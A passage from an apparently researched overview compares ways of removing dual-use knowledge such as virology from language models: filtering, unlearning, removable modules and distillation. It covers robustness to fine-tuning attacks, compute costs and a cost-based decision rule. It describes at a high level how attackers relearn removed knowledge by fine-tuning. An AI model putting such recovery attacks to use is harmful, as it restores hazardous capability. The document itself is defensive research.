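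The table gives each model's *compute penalty*, which is how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to perform equally well. A penalty of 95% on biology, for example, means an unfiltered model would reach the same loss with 5% of the training compute used for the model in the table.

| | Biology (should be high) | Medicine, chemistry and environment (should be low) | General knowledge (should be low) |
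|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% to 6% |

SGTM removed the most biology and did less damage to neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. The filtered models have negative penalties on general text because they trained on more of it. Shilov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed military topics.

The SGTM paper argues that its method offers the best trade-off, because the SGTM model knew the least biology at any given loss on the neighbouring subjects. However, this comparison uses filtered models from partway through training. A developer who mainly wants to protect medicine and chemistry would do better with the finished weak-filter model, whose penalty on those subjects is less than a fifth of SGTM's.

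Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model did.

| | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM was seven times as resistant as RMU and about as resistant as filtering. The attacker had to train on 92 million tokens, equivalent to roughly two-thirds of the biology text in the corpus, and so had to repeat much of the original training.

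SGTM's weaker general knowledge might have explained its resistance, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training was stopped early, when their general knowledge matched SGTM's. SGTM took about as long to recover as the weak-filter model, but its loss on biology fell faster at first, which suggests that part of the removal was superficial.

All these results are measurements of loss. The models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP or other tests of dangerous knowledge.

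In principle, one SGTM run produces two models, a full one for trusted users and a safe one for everyone else. But the Wikipedia model already had an 85% compute penalty on biology before deletion, so the full version would be of little use to a biologist. Setting aside more neurons and masking less reduced this penalty to 30%, and deletion then raised it to 88%, somewhat below the penalty from filtering.

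### Several removable subjects in one model

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a method specifically for producing several versions of a model. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer. The output of the layer's neurons is

output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …,

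where h is the layer's input and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 possible versions of the model.

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. Training always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time, about half the time in the main experiment. On general text, training updates the core and occasionally switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without one.

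How well GRAM isolates a subject depends on how often sensitive text updates the core. Removal is most thorough when sensitive text never updates it, but the model is then worse at both general text and the subjects it keeps. If sensitive text always updates the core, the model does better on both, but much of the sensitive knowledge remains after the developer deletes the module.

Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM on children's stories with 48 labelled topics, four of which had their own modules. They compared it with five alternatives, including:

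- Filtering, with five separately trained models. One saw none of the four topics, and each of the others saw one of them.
- LoRA, with a core model trained on the other 44 topics and a set of added weights fine-tuned for each of the four.
- MaxEnt unlearning, applied to a model trained on everything.

They measured performance with a *compute ratio*, the share of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 1 means the model did as well as the fully trained ordinary model.

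| | General topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came very close to the five filtered models with a single training run. Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on removed topics, presumably because stories about aliens use much the same language as other stories. In one example, a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home. GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

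The second test used models with 800 million parameters and four more realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each made up about 0.25% of the training text. GRAM and LoRA performed about as well as filtering did on general text, on the subjects kept and on those removed. Fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect but affected the other methods much less.

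However, the attack used only about 500,000 tokens per subject, though it could repeat them up to 200 times. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge even from filtered models.

LoRA's results suggest that gradient routing isn't the only way to provide versions of a model with and without a subject. A developer can also filter the subject out of the pretraining data and teach it to a LoRA add-on afterwards. But GRAM did better than LoRA when modules were combined. It was as good at virology with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, whereas combining four LoRA add-ons made the model worse at every subject.

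GRAM also worked much better than filtering or LoRA when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from the training data of a 400-million-parameter model and trained all the modules on the unlabelled text. After the modules were deleted, GRAM's compute ratio on sensitive subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Its ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 instead of 0.99. As in the Spanish test, the missing labels were chosen at random.

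In a third test, with models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM stayed close to filtering at almost every size. With the module off, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on virology. But Roland and colleagues note that larger models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. Larger models also recovered less of the removed knowledge after fine-tuning, partly because the fine-tuning attack stayed the same size while the training data grew. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology with the module on, which the researchers attribute to a change in how they combined training updates. They trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes.

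### What if the targets are millions of separate documents?

A separate module for each document would be impractical for a news archive. Roland and colleagues tested at most 20 modules at once, and removal became somewhat less complete as the number grew.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, let documents share removable neurons instead. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 neurons that were always on and a pool of 8,000 others, called *sinks*. Each article's title determined a fixed, random-looking selection of 100 sinks, which were on whenever the model trained on that article.

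This method separates facts without blocking any gradients. A fact found in only one article tends to be stored in that article's sinks, because few other articles change them. Facts that many articles repeat build up in the shared neurons. When Ghosal and colleagues switched off an article's sinks and used the sinks of the most similar article instead, the model lost most of the facts that only the first article contained. It kept the facts that other articles shared, much like a model retrained without the article. Gradient ascent and NPO damaged knowledge from similar articles about as fast as they removed the target knowledge.

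Switching sinks off doesn't delete anything, so it is no protection once the weights are public. Ghosal and colleagues point out that a developer could also set an article's sinks to zero permanently, but this wouldn't work for many articles. Each article uses one-eightieth of the pool, so after deleting the sinks of k articles, the share of the pool that remains is about

(1 − 1/80)^k.

By this calculation, removing 55 articles also removes half the pool, so the remaining articles lose about half their sinks. A developer who expects to remove a publisher's whole archive should treat the publisher as a single source from the start. Ghosal and colleagues did something similar with the Harry Potter books, and the removal withstood fine-tuning that reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

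Copies can also make text harder to remove. An earlier version of the method, *Memorization Sinks* (2025), isolated text less well when copies of the same passage often had different labels. If dozens of websites reprint an article, its wording could end up in the shared neurons, and switching off the publisher's sinks would not remove it.

### When is this better than filtering?

A developer with a good classifier who needs only one version of a model has little reason to choose a removable module. Filtering is simpler, resists fine-tuning about as well and usually leaves the model slightly better at general tasks. Modules become attractive when labels are unreliable or different users need different knowledge.

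Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of a vetted biosecurity laboratory that needs advanced virology knowledge the company withholds from everyone else. Tiwari and colleagues (2024) had proposed a similar design for confidential data, in which each security domain has its own trained module and the model switches on only the modules a user is allowed to access.

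The developer has to choose the subjects before pretraining and protect the full weights afterwards. Anyone who steals those weights also gets the virology module, which a filtered model does not have. For an open-weight release, the developer would have to delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights.

Like a filtered model, a model without its virology module can still use virology papers included in the prompt. In an online discussion of the work by Roland and colleagues, a reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could work out the missing knowledge. Someone replied that a company running a closed model could monitor prompts for that knowledge, and that having to supply it would at least make misuse harder.

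Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. The experiments were small and left a major uncertainty about what happens after pretraining. Roland and colleagues did not test whether teaching a GRAM model to follow instructions would gradually undo the separation between its modules.

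## What does each route cost?

Training a model consists mostly of multiplying numbers by its weights, so a simple rule gives the compute. For every token, each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction (the forward pass) and about four more when training works out how to change the weights (the backward pass). For a model with P parameters and D training tokens,

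training compute ≈ 6 × P × D.

O'Brien and colleagues published the costs of their filtering experiments in detail, so their model makes a useful yardstick. With 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, the rule gives

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (5.5 × 10^11) ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

They measured 3.1 × 10^22. To save memory, they discarded many intermediate results after the forward pass and recalculated them for the backward pass, which was the main reason the 6 in the formula rose to about 8.3. Other developers may not need to do this, so 2.3 × 10^22 is the fairer figure for comparing routes.

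The run took 15,632 processor-hours, or about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 processors. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that an hour on a comparable processor costs $1.50 to $3.00. At those prices, the run would cost $23,000 to $47,000.

### Filtering

O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter used 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP. They report this as 0.83% of training compute, but the 6PD rule gives about 1.2%. Running the classifier over the flagged documents took less than a third of the filter's compute. Most of the rest was used to run a large language model that labelled documents and wrote examples for training the classifier. A developer can reuse that preparation when filtering a larger corpus.

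Filtering looks much more expensive when measured in GPU time than in FLOP. It took 1.5 days on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is 18% of the GPU time used for training. The GPUs must have completed far fewer operations per hour than in training, perhaps because they sat idle during the keyword search, which runs on CPUs. At the same rental prices, filtering would cost $4,300 to $8,600. Better scheduling could probably reduce this, but a developer who rents by the hour would underestimate the cost by budgeting from FLOP alone.

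Filtering individual tokens means running a classifier over the whole corpus. Rathi and Radford first labelled a sample of text with a 9-billion-parameter model, but considered it too compute-intensive to use on everything. On 550 billion tokens, its forward passes alone would take about 10^22 FLOP, or 44% of the training run. Their final classifier joins two small models, one reading left to right and the other right to left. If each has 224 million parameters, labelling the same corpus takes about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or 2% of the run. If the model being trained had only 1.8 billion parameters, the share would be 8%. The classifier does the same work per token whatever the size of that model, so filtering takes a smaller share of training compute as models grow.

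Glarou and Jaggi's suppression method adds 2% more training steps, which for the 6.9-billion-parameter model would take about 4.5 × 10^20 FLOP on top of what the filter takes.

### Unlearning and returning to a checkpoint

Suppose a developer unlearns a domain from the same model using 50 million tokens. Training takes six operations per parameter and token, and a method such as RMU also needs forward passes through the original model for comparison. Allowing eight operations in total gives

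8 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^7) ≈ 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP,

which is about 0.01% of the original run. At O'Brien and colleagues' training speed, it would take less than an hour and a half on one processor and cost a few dollars. Even 50 million tokens is generous by the standards of current experiments. Lee and colleagues unlearned biology from Gemma-2-2B in 90 steps, each with 40 passages of up to 256 tokens. That is less than a million tokens, or perhaps twice as many if each step used a separate batch of retain text.

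In practice, most of the expense of unlearning comes from finding settings that work and testing the result. A hundred unlearning attempts would take about as much compute as O'Brien and colleagues' whole filter. Testing a model with their fine-tuning attack at ten learning rates would take 340 processor-hours, since each run took 17 hours on two processors. That is about 250 times the processor time of the unlearning, but it would still cost only $500 to $1,000. Models produced by the other routes need the same test.

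Retraining from a checkpoint can take up to as much compute as a full run. If the target appears only in the annealing data, the developer repeats training on 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens, which takes 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP, or 9% of the run. If the target appears throughout pretraining, returning to a checkpoint saves little or no compute.

### Does distillation cost less than retraining?

During distillation, the student goes through ordinary training while the teacher makes a prediction for each token. With S parameters in the student and T in the teacher,

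distillation compute ≈ (6 × S + 2 × T) × D.

If the teacher and student are the same size, distillation takes 8 operations per parameter per token, a third more than the 6 in ordinary training. Distilling the 6.9-billion-parameter model into a fresh student over the whole corpus would take 3.0 × 10^22 FLOP, or 133% of the compute used in the original run.

The correction matters most for UNDO, which matched perfect filtering with 60% to 80% of the training steps. Lee and colleagues describe this as 60% to 80% of the compute, but if every step covers the same amount of text, the ratio in FLOP is

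0.60 × 8/6 = 0.80 to 0.80 × 8/6 ≈ 1.07.

UNDO would then take between 80% and 107% as much compute as retraining. If the student recalculates intermediate results, as O'Brien and colleagues' models did, the teacher adds only about a quarter to the compute for each step, and the range falls to between 74% and 99%.

The paper's appendix lists processors and running times but gives no FLOP count and doesn't account for the teacher. In the arithmetic experiments, each step contained the same number of passages in pretraining and distillation, so the correction applies directly. In the language experiments, the listed settings give 400 passages per step in pretraining and 240 in distillation, so the ratio of steps is a poor estimate of relative compute.

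Counting tokens avoids this problem. At α = 0.6, distillation in the language experiments used about 35% of a 2-billion-token corpus, or 700 million tokens. Including the teacher's compute, this is equivalent to ordinary training on 930 million tokens. The filtered model had trained on only about 1 billion, because removing Korean halved the corpus, so UNDO saved little compute. If the developer had replaced the Korean with more English to keep the run at its original length, UNDO would have used less than half the compute of retraining. The saving therefore depends partly on how much text the filtered model would train on.

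A developer could run the teacher once and store its predictions for several students, but predictions for 550 billion tokens would fill about 280,000 terabytes, assuming Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and two bytes per probability. Storing probabilities for only the most likely tokens would save most of that space, but Lee and colleagues got their results with probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

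### Planned models and replacements

How much a route costs depends largely on what the developer already planned to do. For a company about to pretrain a new model, the only added cost is the filter, at about 1% of the cost of the training run. A company that has already finished its model must also pay for a second run, which brings the added cost to about 101% of a run.

The added expense of distillation also depends on whether a company already planned to distil. Suppose it plans to distil its 6.9-billion-parameter model into a student one-tenth the size, using the same 550 billion tokens. By the formula above, this takes about 10^22 FLOP, more than three-quarters of it for running the teacher. Applying unlearning to the teacher first adds 0.01% of the large model's training compute, plus testing. Lee and colleagues describe this addition as minimal when distillation is already planned.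 If the company distils only to remove knowledge, the whole procedure is an added expense.

Removable modules lower a model's quality as well as requiring more compute. Shilov and colleagues' SGTM model had a compute penalty of 5% to 6% on general knowledge, so a developer would need roughly that much extra training to make up the loss. The developer would also have to label the corpus.

A company that wants filtered and unfiltered versions of a model may not have to pay for two full training runs. Rathi and Radford found that most of filtering's effect appears early in training. They suggest that a developer could therefore start from the filtered model and teach it the missing material fairly efficiently, though teaching it that material would still be expensive for an attacker.

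A developer that replaces a model must also repeat the stages after pretraining. These may include reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training rewards the good ones. Denain and Wu assume that processors reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, because producing answers uses them less efficiently. A computing operation in reinforcement learning therefore tends to cost more than one in pretraining. The developer must then repeat its safety and quality tests and rebuild any specialised versions of the old model. Applying unlearning to a finished model avoids most of this work but still requires new tests.

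A developer that retrains a model doesn't have to repeat the research that led to the original. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares over slightly later periods were 22.6% and 12.3%. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI spending, put research staff at 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a leading model. Staff still have to supervise a second run, but much of their work is already done.

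### Costs other than computing

Labeled documents for training a classifier can cost more than training the language model. O'Brien and colleagues took about 74,000 of their classifier's training documents from expert-sorted papers in the existing WMDP datasets. The WMDP datasets and tests cost at least $200,000 to make, at least four times the estimated cost of one of the team's language model training runs. A developer removing a subject that has no such collection would have to create one. For a frontier model, $200,000 would be negligible compared with the cost of training.

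The developer also can't be sure that a filter has worked until training ends. Small trial runs reduce this risk and use little compute. Training a model with 521 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.14% of the compute for the 6.9-billion-parameter run. But Rathi and Radford found that even their unfiltered models below 1.8 billion parameters were too weak to give useful results on medical exams, so trials this small can measure only how well a model predicts text. If one filter in five failed and the developer had to start again each time, the average compute needed would rise by a quarter of a run, which is far more than the filter itself uses. A failed attempt at unlearning wastes an hour or two.

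Producing a replacement also takes time, and until it is ready the old model either stays in use or has to be withdrawn. O'Brien and colleagues could retrain in five days, but frontier training runs take longer, and their length has been increasing. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the progress in scaling since 2018 to longer training.

Storage is a minor cost by comparison. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, a checkpoint containing each weight and its two running averages, at four bytes per number, takes about 83 gigabytes, so a hundred checkpoints would fit on one large hard disk. For a model with a trillion parameters, a hundred checkpoints would take up 1,200 terabytes. The logs for an exact replay add almost nothing.

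### Prices at the frontier

The most expensive training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses estimates from Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds that the cost has grown about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, after adjusting for inflation. The 2024 Epoch AI study projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

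Companies' total spending is much higher, but it also covers experiments and serving customers. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on all its final training runs in 2024, out of $5 billion on research and development compute. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, and interprets this figure as covering all research compute. If final runs made up the same share of this spending as at OpenAI, they would have cost about $400 million.

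Budgets have grown quickly since then. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the 2026 rate, a $500 million training run equals less than five days' spending.

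The table applies the shares calculated for the 6.9-billion-parameter model to a hypothetical $500 million run. It excludes the cost of human labeling, later training stages and testing. The true shares would differ for a frontier model. Filtering should take a smaller share, and nobody has published the cost of a successful unlearn-then-distill run at that scale.

| Route | Extra compute if the developer is already training or distilling | Compute to replace a finished model | Cost of replacement at $500 million a run |
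|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 0.01% | 0.01% | $60,000 |
| Return to the start of annealing | Not applicable | 9% | $45 million |
| UNDO, at the strength of perfect filtering | Not applicable | 80% to 107% | $400 million to $535 million |
| Document filtering | 1.2% | 101% | $506 million |
| Filtering with suppression during pretraining | 3% | 103% | $515 million |
| Removable module, with extra training to restore quality | 6% to 7% | 106% to 107% | $530 million to $535 million |
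| Unlearning, then full distillation into a model of the same size | 0.01% | 133% | $665 million |

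## At what target size does unlearning stop being the better option?

Unlearning takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to retrain a model. This advantage could shrink as the target grows, because the unlearned model has to end up further from the original. Researchers have worked out how quickly the advantage shrinks in simple models, and their results are a useful starting point for language models.

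### The unlearning complexity ratio

Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues (2025), in *When to Forget?*, define the *unlearning complexity ratio* as

ratio = unlearning time / retraining time,

where time is the number of training steps. Both procedures must reach the same *excess risk* e, which is how far the model's loss on the retained data lies above the lowest possible loss. Unlearning must also meet an (ε, δ) guarantee like the one for rewinding, so that hardly anyone could tell the result from a model that never saw the forget set. A single number, κ, expresses how strict that guarantee is.

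The *noise and fine-tune* algorithm adds random noise to the finished model's weights and then trains the model on the retain set. The noise hides what remains of the forget set, and the training repairs the damage the noise causes. The noise must grow with κ and the forget fraction r, because removing more data can move the best weights further.

How much time this saves depends on what the developer demands. In the *trivial* regime, the developer accepts a fairly high excess risk and a weak guarantee, so adding noise is enough and the ratio is zero. In the *efficient* regime, the model also needs some training, but less than a full run. In the *inefficient* regime, the demands are so strict that every method of this type needs at least a fixed fraction of the retraining time. Exact unlearning is always in this regime because it amounts to an infinitely strict guarantee.

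For noise and fine-tune, Van Waerebeke and colleagues prove that

ratio ≤ constant × (r / (1 − r))² × (1 + dκ²) × e₀ / e,

where d is the number of weights and e₀ is an excess risk so high that an untrained model already meets it. The forget fraction enters as a square, so a target ten times as large raises the bound about a hundredfold. The last column of the table gives the bound for a tiny model with ten weights, κ = 1, e at 0.3% of e₀ and the unknown constant set to 1.

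| Forget fraction | (r / (1 − r))² | Growth from 0.1% | Bound on the ratio in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.004 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 102 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 0.012 | 12,321 | 45 |

Even in this simple example, the break-even size depends on how good the model has to be. The bound reaches 1 when the target is about 1.6% of the data, or about 0.5% if the developer wants a tenth of the excess risk. Above these sizes, unlearning might still be faster, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

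Noise and fine-tune does not use the forget set. A follow-up by Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues (2026), *Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients*, improves on it by doing so. When the original model is fully trained, the total gradient from the forget set exactly cancels the total gradient from the retain set. The developer can therefore compute the retain set's average gradient from the much smaller forget set and use it to make each training step less noisy. The ratio still grows with the square of the forget fraction, but it no longer gets worse as the developer demands a lower excess risk.

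The paper tested the method on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, with forget fractions from 0.1% to 10%. Given the compute of ten retraining passes, the method came closer to the ideal model than retraining did, but its lead shrank as the forget fraction grew. The paper describes fractions of 10% or more as less compelling for unlearning in general, and suggests that developers may prefer to retrain. This is the closest thing to a published threshold, but it comes from a model far simpler than any language model.

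### Data unlike the rest

In theory, the forget data's similarity to the rest of the training data matters as well as its size. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the two are similar, a developer can delete a fixed share of the dataset, however many weights the model has, by continuing to train the old model and adding a little noise.

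The time saved can be modest, though. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, correct an error in Allouah and colleagues' accuracy analysis and describe the speed-up over retraining as only logarithmic. For example, if each pass through the data halves the distance to the best weights, reaching a millionth of the original distance takes 20 passes from scratch and ten from a starting point a thousand times closer.

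When the forget data is very different from the retained data, starting from the old model can be worse than starting from scratch, even if the developer wants to remove only one data point. For example, a model that estimates the average of 999 numbers averaging 5 and one wrong entry of 1,000,000 will give about 1,005. Once the wrong entry is deleted, the correct estimate is 5, and an untrained model that starts at zero is much closer to that than the trained model is.

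Van Waerebeke and colleagues exclude such cases from their bound by assuming a limit on how much any one example can influence the weights. Allouah and colleagues change the original training so that it ignores the most extreme influences at each step. In a test with 1,000 examples, unlearning after ordinary training could take ten times as long as after this robust training. But developers have to adopt the method before training, and it presumably also limits what the model learns from rare but useful data.

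Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, combine size and similarity in one formula. With a common form of regularisation, which penalises large weights,

distance between original and retrained model ≤ (r / μ) × π,

where μ is the strength of the penalty and π measures how badly the retrained model predicts the removed data. Removing 10% of the data gives the same bound as removing 1% that is ten times as hard to predict. If the rest of the data already teaches a model to predict the removed examples, deleting them changes little.

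This helps a publisher whose reports cover the same events as everyone else's. It is a problem for removing virology, because the developer wants the resulting model to predict virology badly. By this measure, the oracle model may be further away the more completely it lacks the domain.

### What if the developer has only the forget set?

Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually doesn't have its training data. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that the model and the forget set are not always enough to reproduce the result of retraining.

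A simple learner shows why. It receives positive examples on a number line and stores only the smallest. Given 3, 5 and 9, it stores 3. Given 3, 8 and 9, it also stores 3. If it is then asked to forget the 3, it should store 5 in the first case and 8 in the second, but the stored model and the request are the same in both, so no algorithm can get both right. To handle any deletion of up to m examples, this learner would have to store roughly m times as much information about its data. A model built for easy deletion may therefore have to store more of its training data, which is a problem if the reason for deletion is privacy.

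Gradient ascent and basic NPO use only the forget set, so this limit applies to them. GradDiff, MaxEnt and RMU also use retained text, though usually a small sample of it.

Regehr and colleagues ask how accurate a model can be after deletion if compute is no object. For a dataset of n examples and a request to delete up to m of them, the lowest achievable error is roughly

1/n + (m/n)² × exp(−2ε / (d + 2)).

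The 1/n term is the ordinary error from having limited data. The other term is the error added by deletion, and it's large because the formula allows for the most damaging possible request. With a million examples, deleting 1,000 makes the two terms equal, and deleting 100,000 makes the deletion term 10,000 times as large as the other.

Retraining from scratch achieves this error with an exponential factor of 1 (ε = 0). Another method can do noticeably better only if ε is larger than about d, the number of weights. For a model with billions of weights, such a guarantee would be meaningless, because it would allow some outcomes to be e^(billions) times more likely after unlearning than after retraining. The algorithm that does better also retrains on the remaining data, so it saves no compute.

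### Why the theory doesn't transfer to language models

Most of these results assume *strong convexity*, meaning that the loss is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. Removing some data then shifts the lowest point a limited distance, and the unlearning method has to move the model's parameters that far. A language model's loss has many low points, so there is no single retrained model to aim for. Van Waerebeke and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions don't apply directly to most neural networks.

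The theory also measures the time to reach a certified guarantee, which methods such as RMU don't offer. Van Waerebeke and colleagues estimate that the ratio of unlearning time to retraining time is around d/n for deleting one of n examples from a model with d weights, under typical requirements. O'Brien and colleagues' model had 6.9 billion weights and 410 million documents, so the ratio is about 17 if each document counts as one example. The theory therefore gives no assurance of a saving even for one document, whereas RMU suppresses a whole subject, without a guarantee, using a ten-thousandth of the training compute.

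The more qualitative conclusions do carry over. The compute needed for removal should depend on how much the model learned from the target data that it could not have learned from the rest. A developer who demands a near-perfect match to a retrained model should expect to use nearly as much compute as retraining would.

### Has anyone measured a break-even size?

No published study seems to have measured the target size at which retraining becomes better than unlearning for a language model. Such a study would have to unlearn targets of several sizes from the same model, pretrain a filtered model for each target, and compare how easily the models relearn the target, which other abilities they lose, and how much compute each method takes. The number of pretraining runs required may be why nobody has done it.

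The closest evidence comes from experiments on image classifiers, which suggest that the target would have to be very large before unlearning took as much compute as retraining, if it ever did. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) reports that retraining took 485 to 701 seconds, while the unlearning methods it highlights took between 5 and 60 seconds, though it warns that other jobs were sharing the processor. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) tested the removal of 30% and 50% of the training images, and its method still took far less compute than retraining.

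A rough calculation for language models points the same way. Suppose unlearning makes one pass through the entire target and an equal amount of retained text, at eight operations per parameter and token. Retraining takes six operations per parameter for each remaining token. With a forget fraction r, the two cost the same when

16 × r = 6 × (1 − r), so r ≈ 27%.

The size at which unlearning stops being the better option is probably higher than this estimate, because unlearning with a small sample of a uniform subject often works about as well as using the full set. Virology and a news archive, at around 1% of the training text, are far below that size.

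Quality declines much earlier. On TOFU, a benchmark of fictional authors, *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that unlearning became steadily harder as the forget set grew from 1% to 5% to 10% of the authors. MUSE showed a similar decline with news articles. But these are percentages of small fine-tuning sets (10% of TOFU is 400 question-answer pairs), so they can't be read as thresholds for pretraining data.

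### A decision rule

Since unlearning almost always uses less compute, a useful comparison has to include what the developer gets for the money. For each route, the developer can add up

total cost = compute and staff + value of lost abilities + probability of harmful recovery × harm,

and choose the route with the lowest total. Retraining is worth its price only if it saves more in lost abilities and expected harm than it adds in compute. If a court or regulator demands exact deletion, the comparison doesn't apply, because approximate unlearning isn't an option.

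The example below applies this rule to the records of 300 people, a publisher's archive and dual-use virology. It assumes a $500 million training run. Unlearning costs $1 million, mostly for staff and testing. Finding the records or articles before training also costs $1 million, and filtering biology costs $6 million. Lost ability is priced at the extra training needed to make up for it, so a compute penalty of 1% costs $5 million. The other assumptions are guesses, chosen to show how the rule works:

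- **Records:** Unlearning causes a 0.1% penalty. Each person's record has a 10% chance of leaking afterwards, which would do $100,000 of harm. Filtering prevents both.
- **Archive:** Unlearning causes a 5% penalty and leaves 2% of the 16 million articles recoverable. Filtering causes no penalty, but copies on other websites leave 0.2% recoverable. There is a 50% chance that the developer has to pay $1,000 for each recoverable article.
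- **Virology:** Unlearning causes a 5% penalty and filtering a 1% penalty. Misuse would do $1 trillion of harm. After unlearning, its probability is 1 in 100,000 if the company keeps the weights private and 1 in 1,000 if it releases them. Filtering halves both probabilities.

| Total cost in millions of dollars | Records | Archive | Virology, private weights | Virology, open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
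| Unlearn the finished model | 4.5 | 186 | 36 | 1,026 |
| Retrain now on filtered data | 501 | 517 | 516 | 1,011 |
| Filter a run that is already planned | 1 | 17 | 16 | 511 |

For the 300 people, unlearning is clearly better than retraining immediately. The expected harm would have to rise from $10,000 to more than $1.6 million per person to change this. The developer can unlearn the records now and leave them out of the next model.

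The choice is closer for the archive and depends on what a court might award. Retraining becomes cheaper than unlearning at an award of about $3,300 per article. If the archive had been used only in annealing, returning to the checkpoint before annealing would be cheaper than either, at about $62 million including the remaining legal risk.

With private weights, unlearning virology costs far less than retraining. Even if retraining on filtered data removed all of the remaining risk, it would prevent only $10 million of expected harm. With open weights, the two options are almost equal. Retraining is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of a $1 trillion disaster by more than about 1 in 2,000.

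Filtered models take longer to relearn the removed knowledge than unlearned ones, but nobody knows how much this reduces risk. A tenfold increase in relearning steps needn't mean a tenfold drop in risk. Filtering also has a drawback that a compute penalty doesn't capture. *ConceptGuard* (2026) points out that removing a dual-use concept from the training data removes its benign uses too. A gene therapy laboratory might value those uses far more than the price of the lost training.

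### Which variable changes the answer most?

Whether a training run is already due makes the biggest reliable difference. If one is, filtering costs $500 million less in every column and becomes the cheapest option in all of them. This conclusion depends little on the guesses about harm. For virology with open weights, filtering is worthwhile in a planned run even if it doesn't lower the risk at all, because it costs $5 million more than unlearning but preserves an extra $20 million worth of the model's abilities.

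Releasing the weights can matter even more, but only when the knowledge is dangerous. In the example, release adds $990 million to the expected harm after unlearning. That figure comes from the assumption that release makes misuse a hundred times as likely, but nobody has measured the actual increase. For the archive, the main effect of release is that the developer can't correct the model later if a publisher finds more recoverable articles.

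Overlap with useful knowledge matters less for the choice between unlearning and immediate retraining. If greater overlap quadrupled the penalty from unlearning, the archive's total cost would rise from $186 million to $261 million, still about half the price of retraining. Overlap could matter more to a company that earns billions from its model, because it might put a much higher price on lost ability.

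Over most of its range, the forget fraction affects the totals least. If unlearning had to process the whole target plus an equal amount of retained text, its compute would cost about $1 million at a forget fraction of 0.1%, $13 million at 1% and $133 million at 10%. None of these costs would reverse the choice for the archive or for virology with private weights.

The price of the training run also matters. For a model as cheap to train as O'Brien and colleagues', retraining would be worthwhile even for the 300 records if those records could still cause $3 million of harm. A university group and a frontier company could therefore make opposite choices about the same documents.

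### Is size the wrong variable?

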